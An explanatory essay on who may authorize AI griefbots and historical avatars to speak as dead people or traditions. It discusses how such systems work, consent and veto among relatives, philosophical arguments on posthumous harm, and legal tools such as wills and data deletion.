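# Who may authorize an AI model to speak for a tradition or a dead person

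## What is being authorized when an AI model speaks for someone?

An AI model can hold a conversation in the voice of a particular dead person, or in the manner of a religious school or an Indigenous people. Such a system is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Its makers steer the program with letters, recordings, messages or sacred texts until its replies resemble those of the person or tradition. The best-known products are griefbots, also called deadbots, which are chatbots or avatars that imitate a dead person, usually for the bereaved. Startups build them from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, and the market is growing, according to Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026). Museums and libraries have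 also begun to build talking historical figures.

Some of these systems are digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-generated voices or likenesses of an identifiable person in a performance that person never gave. Others produce only text. Most of them, with or without a voice, produce attributed speech, meaning new words presented as those of a person or tradition that never said them.

Disputes over AI models that speak for someone are largely about who can give permission, who has a right to object, and whose objection should stop the project. A daughter may long to talk to her dead father again while her brother finds the idea unbearable. A university may own tapes of a ceremony whose performers never imagined that a machine would learn from the tapes. The answers in such cases depend on what the person giving permission is allowing, and that depends on how the model works. Some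 systems add almost nothing to what the person said, while others make up nearly all of their output.

### From playback to invention

The least inventive systems only play recordings. In Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, museum visitors ask questions of Holocaust survivors shown on a screen. Beforehand, an interviewer asks each survivor about 1,000 questions, and the crew films every answer as a separate clip. Software then turns a visitor's question into search terms and plays the clip that fits best. The foundation does not alter the answers. *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025) calls the recordings non-generative and reports that they are in more than a dozen museums. A visitor can trace every word to the survivor, but the software chooses which answer to play, so a true statement can mislead as a reply to a question nobody asked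 the survivor. Staff review the logs and correct poor matches by hand.

Search works on written archives too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a "Fredbot" of his late father, Fred, that replies only with exact quotations from the papers Fred left behind (Morris and Brubaker, 2024, *Generative Ghosts*). Most archive-based systems retrieve relevant passages and then have a language model use them to write a new reply.

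The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library runs a life-size avatar of Roosevelt, which drew close to 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks in July 2026. According to *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026), the avatar draws on a curator-reviewed subset of the library's roughly 300,000 records. Roosevelt died in 1919, so visitors often ask about things the archive cannot cover. For those questions, one model picks a parallel from Roosevelt's own time, chooses one of 108 curated stories and writes a search query. A second model then composes the spoken answer from the search results. In one example, a visitor asks about social media, and the avatar replies that newspapers were its bully pulpit and praises what a citizen with a just cause can do. The passages about the bully pulpit are real, but the opinion on social media is new, and because the avatar gives it in the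 first person, a visitor can't hear which parts come from the archive. The paper says the method lets Roosevelt address present-day topics "without inventing facts". That may be fair as far as facts go, but the archive does not contain Roosevelt's opinion of social media.

Not everything in such an archive is the person's own writing. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a Vincent van Gogh character whose developers filled its searchable store with 1,774 first-person "memories" derived from biographical text and letters. The character can therefore present a biographer's statement as van Gogh's own recollection.

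Designers can impose stricter rules. *PersonaCite* (2026), a tool that simulates interviewees for design research, links its personas' claims to the stored posts behind them and has a persona decline to answer when it lacks evidence. *Mubeen AI* (2025), an Arabic model for heritage, offers historical figures in two modes. One confines the figure to its own writings and reliable biographies of its era, and the other applies the figure's methods and worldview to present issues. Even the strict mode composes answers the historical figure never gave. In the published example, a user asks about artificial intelligence and gets a modest, plausible reply that no knowledge of it has reached "us", and that if this is a new case, "we" would look to the foundations of Islamic law.

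Users tend to prefer chatbots with fewer restrictions. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) reports a test of chatbots that played historical workers for a museum. Most participants preferred "Erik", who had no restrictions on answering, to "Lars", who could not even name a favorite food. The two museum professionals in the test also much preferred Erik, although they had voiced worries about disinformation beforehand.

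A general model needs no archive. Its maker writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, that describes the person and may include some of their messages. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues asked 16 bereaved people to briefly describe someone they had lost, including their relationship and the person's personality and way of communicating. An operator gave these accounts to GPT-4 and passed its replies, lightly edited, into a chat. In one conversation the model spoke as the dead person, and in another it spoke about them in the third person. The listener can trace very little of what such a model says. It has only a page or so about the dead person, written by the mourner, and draws everything else from its general training on text by strangers. One participant noticed this when the model used several Spanish endearments, of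 which her grandmother would have said only "mija".

Manning and colleagues also found that participants cared more about emotional fit than factual accuracy, and that several addressed the third-person narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway. With 16 participants spending about 20 minutes on each version, the study cannot show how common these responses are. They still matter for permission, because a relative who says "that sounds like him" is vouching for a resemblance, which is no evidence that the words have any source in his life.

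Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer continues training an existing model on one author's texts, which adjusts the model's internal numerical settings so that it leans toward that author's vocabulary and habits of argument even when the prompt contains none of the author's writing. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), did this to GPT-3 with the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to Dennett himself to compare his answers with the model's. Nobody can run that check on an author who has died. A reader can trace the output to the body of work as a whole, but seldom to a particular page. Whether fine-tuning is more inventive than prompting is arguable, since the model has taken in far more of the author, but an outsider can at least read a prompt. A community's texts, such as sermons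 or legal opinions, also have many authors who disagreed with one another, and a blend of their views may match none that any of them held.

Adding a cloned voice or a generated face to any of these systems changes none of the words. The company re;memory makes avatars from only photos and a 10-second clip, as Ella Lim notes in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine*. The voice need not even be the person's own; the Roosevelt avatar's comes from an actor's studio recordings. A familiar voice therefore doesn't show where a sentence came from, and *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls for providers to mark, during use, whether a reply replays a recording, retrieves a passage, follows a script or generates something new. A newly generated reply is just a prediction of how the person would react in that moment and context, the researcher Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska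 says in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*.

### Three permissions

In a hypothetical case, a storyteller named Mara died without a will, leaving a husband and two children. A university archive holds her recordings, and she belonged to a people with its own council. A company now offers to build an AI model that speaks as her.

The company might ask for any of three permissions: to use the tapes and any surviving letters or messages, to use Mara's voice or likeness, or to issue new first-person statements that Mara never made. People confuse the three partly because a single line in a contract could cover them all.

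The university may be able to grant access to the tapes, since it keeps them and decides who may listen. That authority does not determine whether an AI may use the voice on them, much less whether it may give an opinion in that voice on a land dispute that began after Mara's funeral. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) gives the example of someone who might be content for relatives to read their diary after their death but object to an AI using it to generate new statements in their name.

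Real projects also show that one permission can exist without another. The survivors in Dimensions in Testimony let the foundation use their recorded answers, faces and voices, and the foundation promised them and their families that it would preserve the integrity of what they said. Nothing in that arrangement lets a model compose a survivor's view of current events. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from her old texts, her Facebook messages and a short description. He had her messages and knew her intimately, but Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had authorized the simulation. They argue that a bereaved person's relationship with the dead may support access to the material without establishing broad authority to speak for them.

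The third permission can also matter when the other two don't apply. The chatbots in the study by Manning and colleagues used only a mourner's description, without recordings or a cloned voice. Mara's daughter could write half a page about her mother and have a chatbot speak as Mara the same evening, without access to the archive. If the university refuses access to the tapes, that decision does not cover whether a chatbot may speak as Mara.

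This permission is the hardest to grant knowingly. Someone who licenses a recording can listen to it first, but nobody can read in advance what a generative model will produce over years of use. Users also shape what it produces, and Lim points out that they can make a griefbot say things the person would not have consented to.

### Consent, standing and veto

Consent is permission from the one represented, or from someone entitled to give it for them. If Mara had agreed to the company's plan while she was alive, she would have consented, at least to the plan as it then stood. Morris and Brubaker call a model that a person makes of themselves first-party and a model that others make third-party, and they divide third-party models by whether the person authorized them, for example in a will. The company's Mara would be third-party and, unless she agreed somewhere other than in a will, unauthorized.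 Her husband could still sign the company's form, but his signature is consent only if he is entitled to give it for her, and neither marriage nor possession of her phone obviously entitles him.

Standing is a recognised right to be heard on a decision or to bring a claim about it. A neighbour can speak against a house extension at a planning hearing, but the extension may still be built. Shi and DiFranzo, who audited the public pages of 93 products, would extend standing to people whose own data or likeness went into the model, who share the records behind it, who have a family or estate role, or who encounter the result directly. The provider would have to receive the objection, preserve the disputed material, say on what authority the model speaks and explain the outcome, but would not have to agree with the objection. If Mara's son has only standing, the company must hear him out but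 may then go ahead.

A veto is the power to stop the model even when others approve of it. If Mara's son has a veto, he can prevent a model from speaking as Mara, even if his father and sister want it to. A veto can also be narrower. Spitale and Germani raise the possibility of letting families veto a bot's output, so that they could remove a sentence without shutting down the model.

The right to stop a model does not imply the right to approve one. A co-owner who can block the sale of a house cannot sell it alone, and Mara's son might likewise have every right to prevent a model from speaking as her but no right to authorize what it says. An argument that relatives deserve a veto therefore doesn't show that they may authorize new speech. That needs a separate argument, which is harder to make because a wrong approval attributes new sentences to Mara, while a wrong refusal leaves the tapes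 as they were.

### Donor, recipient, interactant

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) distinguishes three roles. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the griefbot, including anyone whose data someone else handed over without asking them. The data recipient holds that data after the donor's death. The service interactant is the person meant to talk with the griefbot. One person can fill two roles, as when a granddaughter uploads her grandmother's voice messages and then chats with the griefbot. The paper recommends that providers seek consent from both donors and interactants, so that a dying father, for instance, cannot sign his children up for conversations they never wanted.

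Mara is the donor in the invented case. The university is a recipient, and so are her husband and children if they kept her messages. The interactants would be her family if the company plans to sell a private griefbot, or schoolchildren and tourists if it plans to sell an exhibit.

The council has no obvious place in this scheme, which was developed using three fictional families. It holds no tapes, it did not speak on them, and the company has no plans for it to chat with Mara. But if some of the stories on the recordings belong to the people and Mara was one of their tellers, then she is not the only donor, and a model that tells those stories as "I" also speaks for others.

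## Can a dead person be wronged by being made to speak?

Suppose Mara's husband, both her children and the council all like the company's plan, but Mara would have hated it. If anyone still has a reason to stop, it is probably what the company would be doing to Mara herself. Philosophers distinguish harming a person, or making things go worse for her, from wronging her, or violating a duty owed to her. For example, a thief who steals a smoker's cigarettes wrongs him, even though smoking less may improve his health.

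Who may object depends on whether the dead can be wronged. If the company can wrong Mara, someone can object on her behalf, and the main question is what she wanted. If it can't, anyone who objects has to appeal to their own interests or to a duty the company owes to no one in particular.

### The argument from Epicurus

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) wrote in a letter that death is nothing to us, because "when death is present, then we are not". He wanted to cure people of the fear of dying and had no interest in how they treat the dead, but his reasoning carries over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), which its author revised in July 2026, reconstructs it step by step. Applied to events after death, it goes like this:

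1. Only a person's own experiences are good or bad for her in themselves.
2. Anything else is bad for her only if it causes her to have bad experiences.
3. The dead have no experiences.
4. So nothing that happens after a person's death is bad for her.

Many philosophers reject the first premise. Heathwood's *Posthumous Harm* (2026) recounts Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, but who never finds out and never suffers for it. Most people think his life is going worse than he believes. If they are right, something can be bad for a person without affecting her experience, so the fact that Mara will never hear the chatbot doesn't show that it can't be bad for her.

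Giving up that premise does not get rid of the difficulty, though, because the man in Nagel's example is alive. Heathwood calls what remains the Problem of the Missing Subject:

1. Something is bad in itself for a person at a given time only if she exists at that time.
2. A person stops existing when she dies.
3. So nothing that happens after her death is bad for her in itself.
4. If nothing after her death is bad for her in itself, nothing after her death is bad for her through its consequences either.
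5. So nobody can harm the dead.

The first of these premises limits when the damage can occur, but not when its cause can. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm a child born there two years later, although the child did not exist when the waste was dumped. That case differs from Mara's because the child exists by the time the illness occurs, whereas Mara no longer exists after her death.

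The second premise assumes that there is no afterlife. A family that believes its ancestors are listening will reject it, and for that family the puzzle disappears, since the living could distress an ancestor just as they could distress a living person. The argument also does not imply that death itself is harmless. Someone can hold that Mara's death was a misfortune for her, because it took away years she would have enjoyed, and that nothing done afterwards makes it worse.

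### Can an interest outlive its owner?

In *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as the invasion of an interest, meaning a stake in how something turns out. He distinguished the fulfilment of a want, which occurs when the thing wanted comes about, from its satisfaction, which occurs when the person feels content because she believes it has come about. The dead cannot feel satisfaction, but what they wanted can still happen or fail to happen. Most interests nevertheless die with their owner, since nobody can finish her own novel or enjoy her garden after death. A few survive, "in a manner of speaking", such as the desire for a good reputation, for the triumph of a cause and for the welfare of one's children.

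He defends this with two cases. In one, somebody spreads a libel about him among hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country, and he never learns of it. He thinks it has harmed him anyway, because he cares about his reputation itself and not only about hurt feelings. In the other, an enemy waits until he is dead and then forges documents to show that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist. Since he could be harmed without knowing it while he was alive, he sees no reason why death should make a difference.

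A critic will answer that the difference is that a dead person no longer exists to be wronged. George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) tries to identify who the victim is. According to Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, Pitcher holds that it is the person who once lived, not the corpse or some ghostly successor: "All wrongs committed against the dead are committed against their ante-mortem selves." He asks the reader to imagine that the philosopher George Berkeley had a son with a condition bound to kill him young. Berkeley would then have been, throughout the boy's life, a father whose son was going to die early. This would have been a misfortune for Berkeley whether or not he knew it, and even if he had died before his son.

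Pitcher holds that the later event makes something true of the earlier time but causes nothing in it. If the world blew up under Ronald Reagan's successor, he writes, then Reagan was already the next-to-last president while he was in office. On this account, if Mara cared during her life that nobody should put words in her mouth, and the company does so ten years after her funeral, then it was already true while she was alive that her wish would be defeated.

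Ernest Partridge rejects both versions. "After death no events can alter a moment of a person's life", he wrote in 1981, and he held that thwarting a desire can harm someone only while she still has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Derek Parfit's answer that only some desires depend on their own survival. A person who wants ice cream tomorrow wants it on the condition that she'll still feel like it, but a person who wants her children to do well attaches no such condition. Heathwood lists another critic, Joan Callahan, among the philosophers who think that an event must affect a person's experience to be good or bad for her. On that view, Feinberg's remote libel doesn't harm its target, dead or alive.

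Hauskeller adds two objections to Pitcher. The first is that if Mara's wish was already going to be defeated in 1995, then the future was fixed in 1995. This is not very convincing, since a statement about tomorrow can be true without anything forcing tomorrow to turn out that way. The second is more troublesome. Imagine an author whose masterpiece burns just after her death, so that her life turns out to have gone worse. Two centuries later somebody finds a copy, and her life turns out to have gone well, until everyone forgets her after another thousand years. Pitcher could reply that the facts never change, only our verdict. But he would still have to accept that an event a million years from now bears on how well Mara's life went, which is hard to believe.

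There is much less disagreement about whether the dead can be wronged. Partridge and Hauskeller both deny that anyone can harm the dead but hold that we can wrong them. Hauskeller compares harming to kicking, which requires that the other person be there, and wronging to remembering, which does not. The comparison fits attributed speech particularly well, because we can misquote people who are no longer there, such as Socrates.

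Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, argues that the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged. Heathwood warns that anyone who thinks harm requires an existing victim may have to say the same about wrongs. A sceptic can also accept that we misquote Socrates but argue that this wrongs our listeners rather than Socrates.

### A promise, a libel and an unwanted griefbot

Suppose Mara, in hospital, makes her daughter promise that nobody will ever turn the tapes into a talking machine, and a year after the funeral the daughter signs the company's form. Nagel thought that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person. Pitcher agrees, while Partridge and Hauskeller would call it a wrong but not a harm. Only on a view like Taylor's does Mara have no complaint. The case is strong because the obligation arose while Mara was alive to receive the promise. But it proves little about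 harm, since, as Heathwood points out, the promise alone may explain why the daughter should not sign. The promise also binds only the daughter, because her brother and the company made none.

Now suppose the model, speaking as Mara, falsely tells museum visitors that she used to sell her people's sacred objects. This resembles Feinberg's example of the forged documents. In *Speaking of the dead*, Scarre (2012) follows Pitcher in treating the person who once lived as the real subject of posthumous slander, and concludes that moral status does not fade with time. If that is right, a museum owes Theodore Roosevelt's reputation as much care as that of someone who died last spring, even though his widow is no longer alive to object.

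Libel, however, is a poor test of whether the dead have claims, because it always has living victims too. The visitors now believe something false, and Mara's children have to live with it. If nobody believed the story, Mara's reputation wouldn't suffer and there would be no libel.

The case of the unwanted griefbot avoids those complications. Mara told friends that she would hate to become a chatbot, but she never asked anyone to promise not to make one. Her husband builds one anyway, for himself. It speaks kindly, sounds like her, says nothing she would have found absurd, and tells him that it is a program. No one else ever learns of it. He has not deceived anyone or broken a promise.

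Feinberg and Pitcher can say that he has defeated one of Mara's interests only if the wish mattered to her. Feinberg measures harm by well-considered wants, and Pitcher by a person's more important desires, so a grimace at an advertisement would not be enough. Their accounts apply even less to a woman who died in 1990 and never imagined griefbots, because she had no wish about them to defeat, although she may have cared about privacy in general.

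The better complaint is probably that the husband made a decision that belonged to Mara. Heathwood lists comparable cases, such as releasing a dead artist's unreleased works or using a dead person's eggs or sperm against their wishes. People who disagree about harm can agree that something is wrong in these cases. The griefbot is worse than the unreleased works in one respect, since the artist at least made the works. The complaint assumes that each of us has authority over who speaks as us in the first person, and it doesn't depend on Mara's life having gone worse. But it also assumes that her authority outlasts her. Taylor would deny this, and no argument about posthumous harm establishes it. How far a recorded refusal binds others is a further question.

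### Reasons that need no dead victim

Someone who finds all this too speculative still has grounds for restricting such models.

People make wills and plan their funerals because they expect others to carry out their wishes. Partridge denies that the dead have interests and bases our duties concerning them on this expectation. Alfred Nobel would probably not have endowed a prize if he had expected his survivors to ignore his will. Survivors who ignore a will make everyone, themselves included, less confident that their own wills will be followed. In *The right to stay dead*, a 2026 opinion piece in National Magazine, a Canadian estates lawyer points out that Canadians can give binding instructions about their kidneys and corneas but not about their face or voice. The lawyer proposes a national register where people could refuse to be simulated after death.

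On this ground, an executor or a public body that keeps a register of recorded wishes may object when a company ignores one. Other people have a stake in the general rule but no special say in Mara's case. The ground gives little protection to people who left no instructions. It is also weak against a secret breach, because the husband's private griefbot won't shake anyone's confidence if nobody hears of it.

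Relatives have interests of their own. The same lawyer imagines a widow who feeds wedding videos and saved voicemails into an app, so that her two small children can say goodnight to it and hear a reply. The lawyer isn't certain this is wrong but thinks the children are the ones harmed. Researchers think children come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent. A parent's voice that keeps answering works against that understanding.

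If the objection rests on a griefbot's effect on the living, anyone affected may raise it, including people outside the family. Small children need someone other than the parent who built the griefbot to raise it for them. In The Hastings Center's *Griefbots Are Here, Raising Questions of Privacy and Well-being* (2024), the bioethicist Craig Klugman gives the example of an abuse victim who comes across an AI version of the dead abuser in an advertisement. But this objection depends on the feelings of the living, not the wishes of the dead, so a son who enjoys the chatbot has nothing to complain of, even if his mother would have minded. The estates lawyer calls protecting the dead person's wishes and protecting the child "two different labours" and doubts that one rule can do both.

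The public has an interest in knowing what people really said. When the Roosevelt avatar offers an opinion on social media, a visitor may go home and quote it. An archive, a historian, Mara's council or any listener who mistook an invented sentence for a real one can object on this ground, whether or not they are related to Mara. They can reasonably ask mostly for labelling and correction. The lawyer in National Magazine would require every simulation to disclose that it is a machine and would forbid it from expressing opinions as the dead person. Honesty clearly justifies the first rule but does not justify the second on its own, since a clearly labelled invention misleads no one. This interest gives nobody a reason to interfere with Mara's husband at his kitchen table.

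The last ground is respect for human remains. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), proposed that firms dealing in the data of dead users should borrow from the conventions that govern archaeological exhibitions. A museum owes a skeleton dignified treatment even when nobody knows whose it was, and on this view letters, photographs and message histories deserve similar treatment. De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, offers a theory that would fit this view. He accepts that, strictly speaking, we cannot harm the dead, but argues that they are "past human beings who have posthumous dignity".

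This may not escape the original puzzle. Scarre, in *‘Sapient trouble-tombs’?*, asks how anything archaeologists do to bones can be a harm or a wrong if death extinguishes the self, and the same question applies to an inbox. Dignity also permits a good deal. Museums exhibit human remains, so a respectful griefbot might be acceptable too. And while the tapes are among Mara's remains, a newly generated sentence is not. The appeal to dignity therefore bears on what the university does with its archive, but hardly at all on a chatbot that her daughter writes from half a page of memories.

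The museum comparison is most useful for deciding who may object. The duty falls on whoever holds the material, so a professional body or regulator can enforce it without finding a relative, and it covers people whose families have died out. By itself, the duty gives the family no special power to refuse or approve.

### Leaving the question open

Writers on griefbots can try to avoid choosing among these grounds. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* that a therapist might one day use an avatar of the dead person in existing exercises such as the "empty chair", in which a patient speaks to an absent parent and then answers as the parent. In a footnote, they assume that ethical norms apply to our treatment of the dead, while "bracketing questions about who the ultimate subject of those norms is".

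For part of their purpose, they can reasonably leave the source of the duty open. They recommend research, not immediate use, and people can agree that some duty exists without agreeing on its source, much as people with different moral theories agree that theft is wrong. They have more difficulty saying what the duty requires. They acknowledge that simulating someone without prior consent may violate that person's dignity or privacy, and that therapy may call for an inaccurate avatar, for example one that leaves out an abusive parent's hostile language so that the patient can work towards forgiveness. They answer that actors who play historical figures also take liberties, and that a similar standard seems reasonable in a private, supervised session.

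Whether that answer works depends on the question they set aside. If the norms exist to keep the public record honest, a private session doesn't threaten that record, and the comparison with actors succeeds. If the norms exist to protect living relatives, the patient's sister might object, and the comparison doesn't answer her objection. If the claim belongs to the parent, the therapist needs to know whether the parent refused, and an actor's freedom to depart from the facts is irrelevant to that. An abusive parent's refusal may well count for less than a child's recovery, but nobody can judge the weight of the parent's claim without deciding whether the parent has one.

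The comparison is also weak because an actor typically studies a part from the outside and does not train on the character's private messages. Hatherley and colleagues say an avatar may be better than a therapist wearing a deepfaked face because it learns from the dead person's own written communication and captures a distinctive voice that no therapist could reproduce. But the dead person has the most reason to object to this very feature.

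Klugman doesn't ask whether a dead person can be wronged by being made to speak. He endorses seeking consent from the people whose data goes into a griefbot, but his example of a privacy problem is a living man whose changes to his grandmother's recipe end up in a company's cookbook. He discusses the grandmother's own secrets only in the case of someone who commissions a ghost of herself and can leave them out.

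In many disputes, setting aside whether the dead can be wronged does no damage, because a living person has a complaint that supports the same outcome. The question matters for Mara's husband and his private griefbot. His family is content, the chatbot deceives nobody, and it might not use any of her recordings. If she left no formal refusal, even the argument from assurance gives an executor little to enforce. The only objection left is that Mara did not want the griefbot, and a rule-maker who has set aside whether her wishes count will have no reason to ask what they were.

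## Does consent or refusal before death settle the matter?

Mara left nothing in writing, but other people have, and some helped build the system that now speaks for them. If the wishes of the dead count for anything, these cases are easier than Mara's. They are still not easy, because people can only agree to what they can foresee, and it is hard to foresee what a model will say over decades of generating new sentences.

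### Two men who took part

James Vlahos, a journalist, began recording his father's life story after doctors found that John Vlahos had stage 4 lung cancer. John died in February 2017. The transcripts came to 91,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot*, and James at first planned only to keep them on a bookshelf. He then used software from a company called PullString to build "Dadbot", a chatbot on Facebook Messenger.

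James explained the method in Texas Public Radio's *Creating A 'Dadbot' To Talk With A Dead Father* (2017). He wrote a line for the bot, thought of all the ways a user might react, and linked each reaction to the next piece of dialogue. Sometimes the bot plays a recording instead. When James asked it on air for a song, it played John singing about beating Stanford at football. Because Dadbot can only say what James put into it, anyone with enough patience could read the whole script in advance and strike out lines.

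John gladly talked and sang for his oral history, but that was not the same as agreeing to become a chatbot. James had the idea for the chatbot around the time of the diagnosis, early enough to ask his father about it separately. A son who has the idea only after the funeral would have to guess from the tapes whether his father would have agreed.

Michael Bommer, a 61-year-old entrepreneur in Berlin who was dying of colon cancer, agreed to a much more open-ended arrangement, an AI version of himself that composes its answers instead of replaying them. His wife, Anett, had told him she would miss being able to ask him questions. His friend Robert LoCascio ran Eternos, a startup that builds AI versions of people for their families, and offered to make one of him as a gift. According to CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief*, Eternos records a client speaking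 300 phrases, such as "the door is open", and turns them into a synthetic voice in two days of computing. Bommer also told the system 150 stories about his life, he said in an interview with NPR (2024). It combines the company's own model with large language models from Meta, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral AI.

Few people will give better consent than Bommer did. He had worked with LoCascio at a software company, he chose the stories himself, and he tested the result by pretending to be Anett and asking about their first date. He also knew that the system would go beyond his stories. He explained that if Anett asked about a noise in the car, it could find an answer on the internet and give it in his manner, first saying how good it was that she was home safe.

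Anett was less sure. She had welcomed the project partly because it made that part of his life a little better, and she had used the voice only for testing. "For me, it is a machine," she told NPR. She imagined sitting on the sofa with a glass of wine and one of his old sweaters, though she said she might feel differently after he died. Michael said the family could hang the AI on the wall like a picture or put it in a drawer, and that he could not influence their choice. His consent allowed Eternos to build the griefbot but did not oblige Anett to talk to it.

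### What the agreement left open

Bommer had died by September 2024, when DW's *Beyond the grave* (2024) described the AI telling stories in his place, so he could no longer correct it. He had given it principles, such as staying calm and de-escalating, and those may be enough for a noisy car. But Eternos also lets clients train the system on their political views. If a grandchild asked the voice about an election in 2040, the principle of staying calm would not show how Bommer would have voted.

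The companies that supply the language models also keep replacing them. A new model using the same voice and 150 stories may answer the same question differently, and Bommer could try only the version available in his last months. Wellett Potter, a law lecturer, warns in ThePrint's *Would you sign up for an 'AI afterlife'?* that a griefbot's answers may drift until it no longer resembles the person, and that it is unclear what the bereaved could do about it. Potter adds that people who consent now can hardly anticipate how new technologies will change the use of their data.

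LoCascio says the legal rights in the AI belong to the person it imitates and can pass to relatives like an asset. This may stop technology companies from controlling it, but the owner of an asset can normally sell it or put it to a new use. Bommer called his AI an "intelligent digital memoir" for the next generations. It would be odd if inheriting it gave a grandson the power to put it on a public website or add opinions Bommer never expressed.

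The company running the service may also fail. StoryFile, which lets users question prerecorded videos, filed for bankruptcy protection owing about $4.5 million, and its chief executive told reporters that it was setting up a system to give families their materials if it folded. HereAfter AI, which James Vlahos founded after making Dadbot, promises that customers could download their recordings if it had to close. That would preserve much of the service, because HereAfter plays back the recordings themselves. Someone who downloaded the recordings behind a generative griefbot would still lose the chatbot.

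Eternos stayed open but changed its business. LoCascio found that most people interested in the company were not preparing for death, according to The American Bazaar, and it became Uare.ai. Its announcement, *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence*, offers creators and professionals digital twins to help them grow audiences and "monetize their knowledge". A client who trusted a memorial company with his voice has not obviously agreed to give it to a company in this new business.

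Mauricio Figueroa, in JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law*, thinks that HereAfter's signed contract with the person who records the memories may settle several questions about privacy and personality rights. He finds it unclear whether a company could have a dead coffee drinker recommend a brand of coffee. HereAfter's chief executive said the company had no such plans, but Figueroa calls this only good intentions. He also asks who is responsible if a griefbot tells the family that someone was adopted, or that the dead person had been planning a divorce. The dead person's consent can't settle that question, because the secret partly belongs to someone else.

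Often there is no contract recording a dead person's consent. Two years after the actress Suzanne Somers died, her husband, Alan Hamel, unveiled an AI "Suzanne Twin". *Suzanne Somers Lives Again as AI Clone Built by Her Husband* (Ticong, 2025) reports that he said it fulfilled a plan the couple had discussed decades earlier. He may well be right about the plan, but he wanted the twin and is the only witness to her consent, and nobody could have described today's systems to her at the time. Her agreement is some evidence of what she would have accepted, but it can't show which version of the idea she had in mind.

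### Saying no in advance

A refusal needs less foresight than consent, since people can reject a whole category without imagining everything in it. In the 1990s, the comedian Robin Williams feuded publicly with Disney over its use of his Genie character to sell products to children. He later placed his publicity rights in a trust and prohibited all commercial use of them for 25 years after his death, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams’ kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court*. He died in 2014, so the ban lasts until 2039. The Windfall Foundation, a charity he created, may then exploit the rights for the remaining 45 years of California's 70-year term. *Robin Williams’ Publicity Rights* (2015) notes that the ban covers holograms in films and television shows, and that the trust also sought a charitable tax deduction, which may explain part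 of the arrangement.

Robin Williams's refusal has force because somebody holds the rights to his image and can act on them. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2015) describes a deed that transferred those rights to Windfall, so anyone else needs its consent to use his image. As a charity, Windfall also doesn't need to agree with his children. But this protection depends on a right that has commercial value, and it doesn't stop a fan at home from asking a chatbot to talk like him.

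Enforcing a dead person's wishes can also burden the living. Adam Yauch of the Beastie Boys, who died in 2012, restricted the use of his image and music, and the surviving members have had to fight legal disputes with an energy-drink maker and a toy company.

A person who isn't famous can put a refusal in a will. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026), a law firm's guide to estate planning, recommends a directive that explicitly grants or denies permission for "AI persona replication". The executor would normally enforce it. According to the guide, however, an estate may be unable to stop a private recreation, because the new American laws mostly target fraud and commercial gain.

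Peacock, in *When the Dead Text Back*, explains why the law protects the dead so little. In the United States, the right to privacy ends at death, and the protections that survive are typically limited to dignified burial and medical privacy. Stronger protection would restrict the free speech of outsiders and might bind relatives to unreasonable instructions. These are serious objections when a dead person wanted to control what people write or remember about her. A widower should be free to write imaginary letters from his wife, even if her will forbids it.

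They are weaker reasons for letting a company train a model on Mara's messages after she refused. Her refusal stops nobody from speaking about her and deprives the living only of a product they never had. An executor holding her written refusal could properly keep her phone and letters from the company, and it is hard to see why any heir should have the power to overrule Mara. The executor would have little more than the moral argument against her husband's private chatbot.

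### Deleting the data instead

In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025) proposes regulating the material from which companies make replicas. The dead would have a right to have their personal data deleted, and a representative such as an executor would exercise it within 12 months. Haneman prefers this to letting people decide in their wills whether anyone may recreate them, and thinks existing law is probably enough to deal with unauthorized commercial replicas.

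The proposal responds to a weakness in the rules on dead people's online accounts. Many American states have adopted a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, that ranks three sources of authority. If the user named someone to manage the account after death through a tool the platform offers, that choice comes first and overrides a will. Estate documents come second, and the platform's terms of service decide if the user left neither. Peacock notes that most Americans die without a will, and that lower-income people, Black and multiracial people, and women have historically been less likely to have one, so companies' terms often govern. The act does not require platforms to offer permanent deletion.

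A right of deletion would help people who aren't famous. It would also spare courts from judging whether a chatbot's sentences insult the dead, since they would only have to check whether the company erased the data.

Deleting Mara's account, though, leaves every message she sent her daughter on the daughter's phone. Someone can also write a chatbot from a half-page description without using the account. If a company has already trained a model on the messages, erasing them doesn't remove what the model learned.

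Twelve months is also a short time for grieving relatives to decide, and one of them could build a griefbot before they reach a decision. If the dead person left no instructions, the representative's own preference may decide the matter, and one relative could destroy what the others treasure.

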